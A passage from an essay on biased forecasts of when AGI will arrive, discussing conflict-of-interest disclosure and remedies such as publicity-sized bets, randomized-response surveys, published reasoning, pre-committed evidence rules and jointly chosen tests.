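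Disclosure can also put social pressure on the person receiving advice. A patient might turn down a drug trial simply because they dislike risk, but if the doctor has just disclosed that they earn money from the trial, refusing can look like an accusation of corruption. Some patients may therefore trust the advice less yet feel more pressure to follow it. This is less of a problem for someone reading a forecast at home than for an employee whose boss predicts AGI at a staff meeting.

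Laws that make drug companies publish their payments to doctors have had mixed results. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021) reports that a disclosure law in Massachusetts reduced prescriptions for branded and generic antidepressants, antipsychotics and statins. A federal law had little effect on average payments to prescribers, but companies ended up paying more to fewer doctors. Another study found that in states with public disclosure, payments fell among doctors who had accepted less than $100 and rose among those who had accepted more. Publicity may have embarrassed doctors with little to gain into refusing payments, while the most committed kept taking them.

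If AI companies had to publish every payment to commentators, some with small consulting fees might likewise give them up, while those with large fees might keep them. Disclosure would still help a careful listener identify a bias, but the evidence from the jar of coins is a reason not to assume that ordinary listeners would then correct for it.

### Remedies for different motives

People discount badly, so it would be better to get less biased forecasts in the first place. How to do that depends on why the forecast is biased, and especially on whether the speaker believes it.

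A bet can expose someone who exaggerates for money or status, but only if it is large compared with what they gain from the publicity. Suppose a founder offers an even bet of $10,000 that AGI will arrive by 2030, and the publicity is worth $5,000 to the company. The founder breaks even if the chance of AGI by then is only 25%, because the publicity offsets the expected loss. With a $100,000 bet and the same publicity, the founder would need a 47.5% chance to break even, so offering the larger bet is much stronger evidence that they believe the forecast.

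Secret bets would remove the publicity altogether, but the public would then need a trusted organisation to collect them and report the odds. Neither kind of bet does much to correct bias that comes from sincere hope.

Anonymous surveys remove most of the reward for pleasing investors or an audience, but people at a small laboratory may worry that their employer will recognise their answers. A method that survey researchers use for embarrassing questions could help. Suppose each of 100 employees secretly tosses a coin, says "yes" if it lands heads, and otherwise answers honestly whether they expect AGI by 2030. If 70 say "yes", about 50 of those answers came from people who tossed heads. The other 20 came from the 50 or so people who tossed tails, so about 40% of employees expect AGI by then.

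No one can tell what any particular employee believes, because a "yes" might be the result of the coin toss. But the method needs a fairly large group, so it wouldn't work for the heads of the five biggest laboratories. It also doesn't correct for wishful thinking or self-selection.

Publishing the reasoning behind a forecast helps counter bias from all three motives, because others can check part of the claim instead of taking it on trust. If a forecaster says that AGI will follow once AI can complete month-long projects, critics can separately examine the trend in project length and the assumption that AGI will follow from that ability, without guessing what the forecaster wants. The reasoning may still be selective. A laboratory could reduce this problem by announcing its tests in advance and publishing all the results, so that outsiders know how many tests it ran.

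To reduce bias from hope and fear, it helps to decide how to interpret evidence before seeing it. Kunda found that having to justify a view reduced bias only when people knew they would have to do so before they saw the evidence. So before a new AI system comes out, a forecaster could write down which results would move their predicted date earlier, which would move it later, and by how much. Explaining away an unwelcome result would then mean contradicting their own rule. The record would also make it more difficult for a founder to redefine success, or for a sceptic to demand a harder test each time AI passed one.

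It also helps to have people with opposite stakes choose the test together. Marcus and Brundage did this when they agreed on ten tasks for their bet about AI in 2027. Each had a reason to object to tasks that unfairly favoured the other, which gives outsiders some protection against a biased test even if neither man was neutral. But they still had to agree on what would count as completing each task, and a bet on ten tasks can't settle when AI will be able to do everything else.
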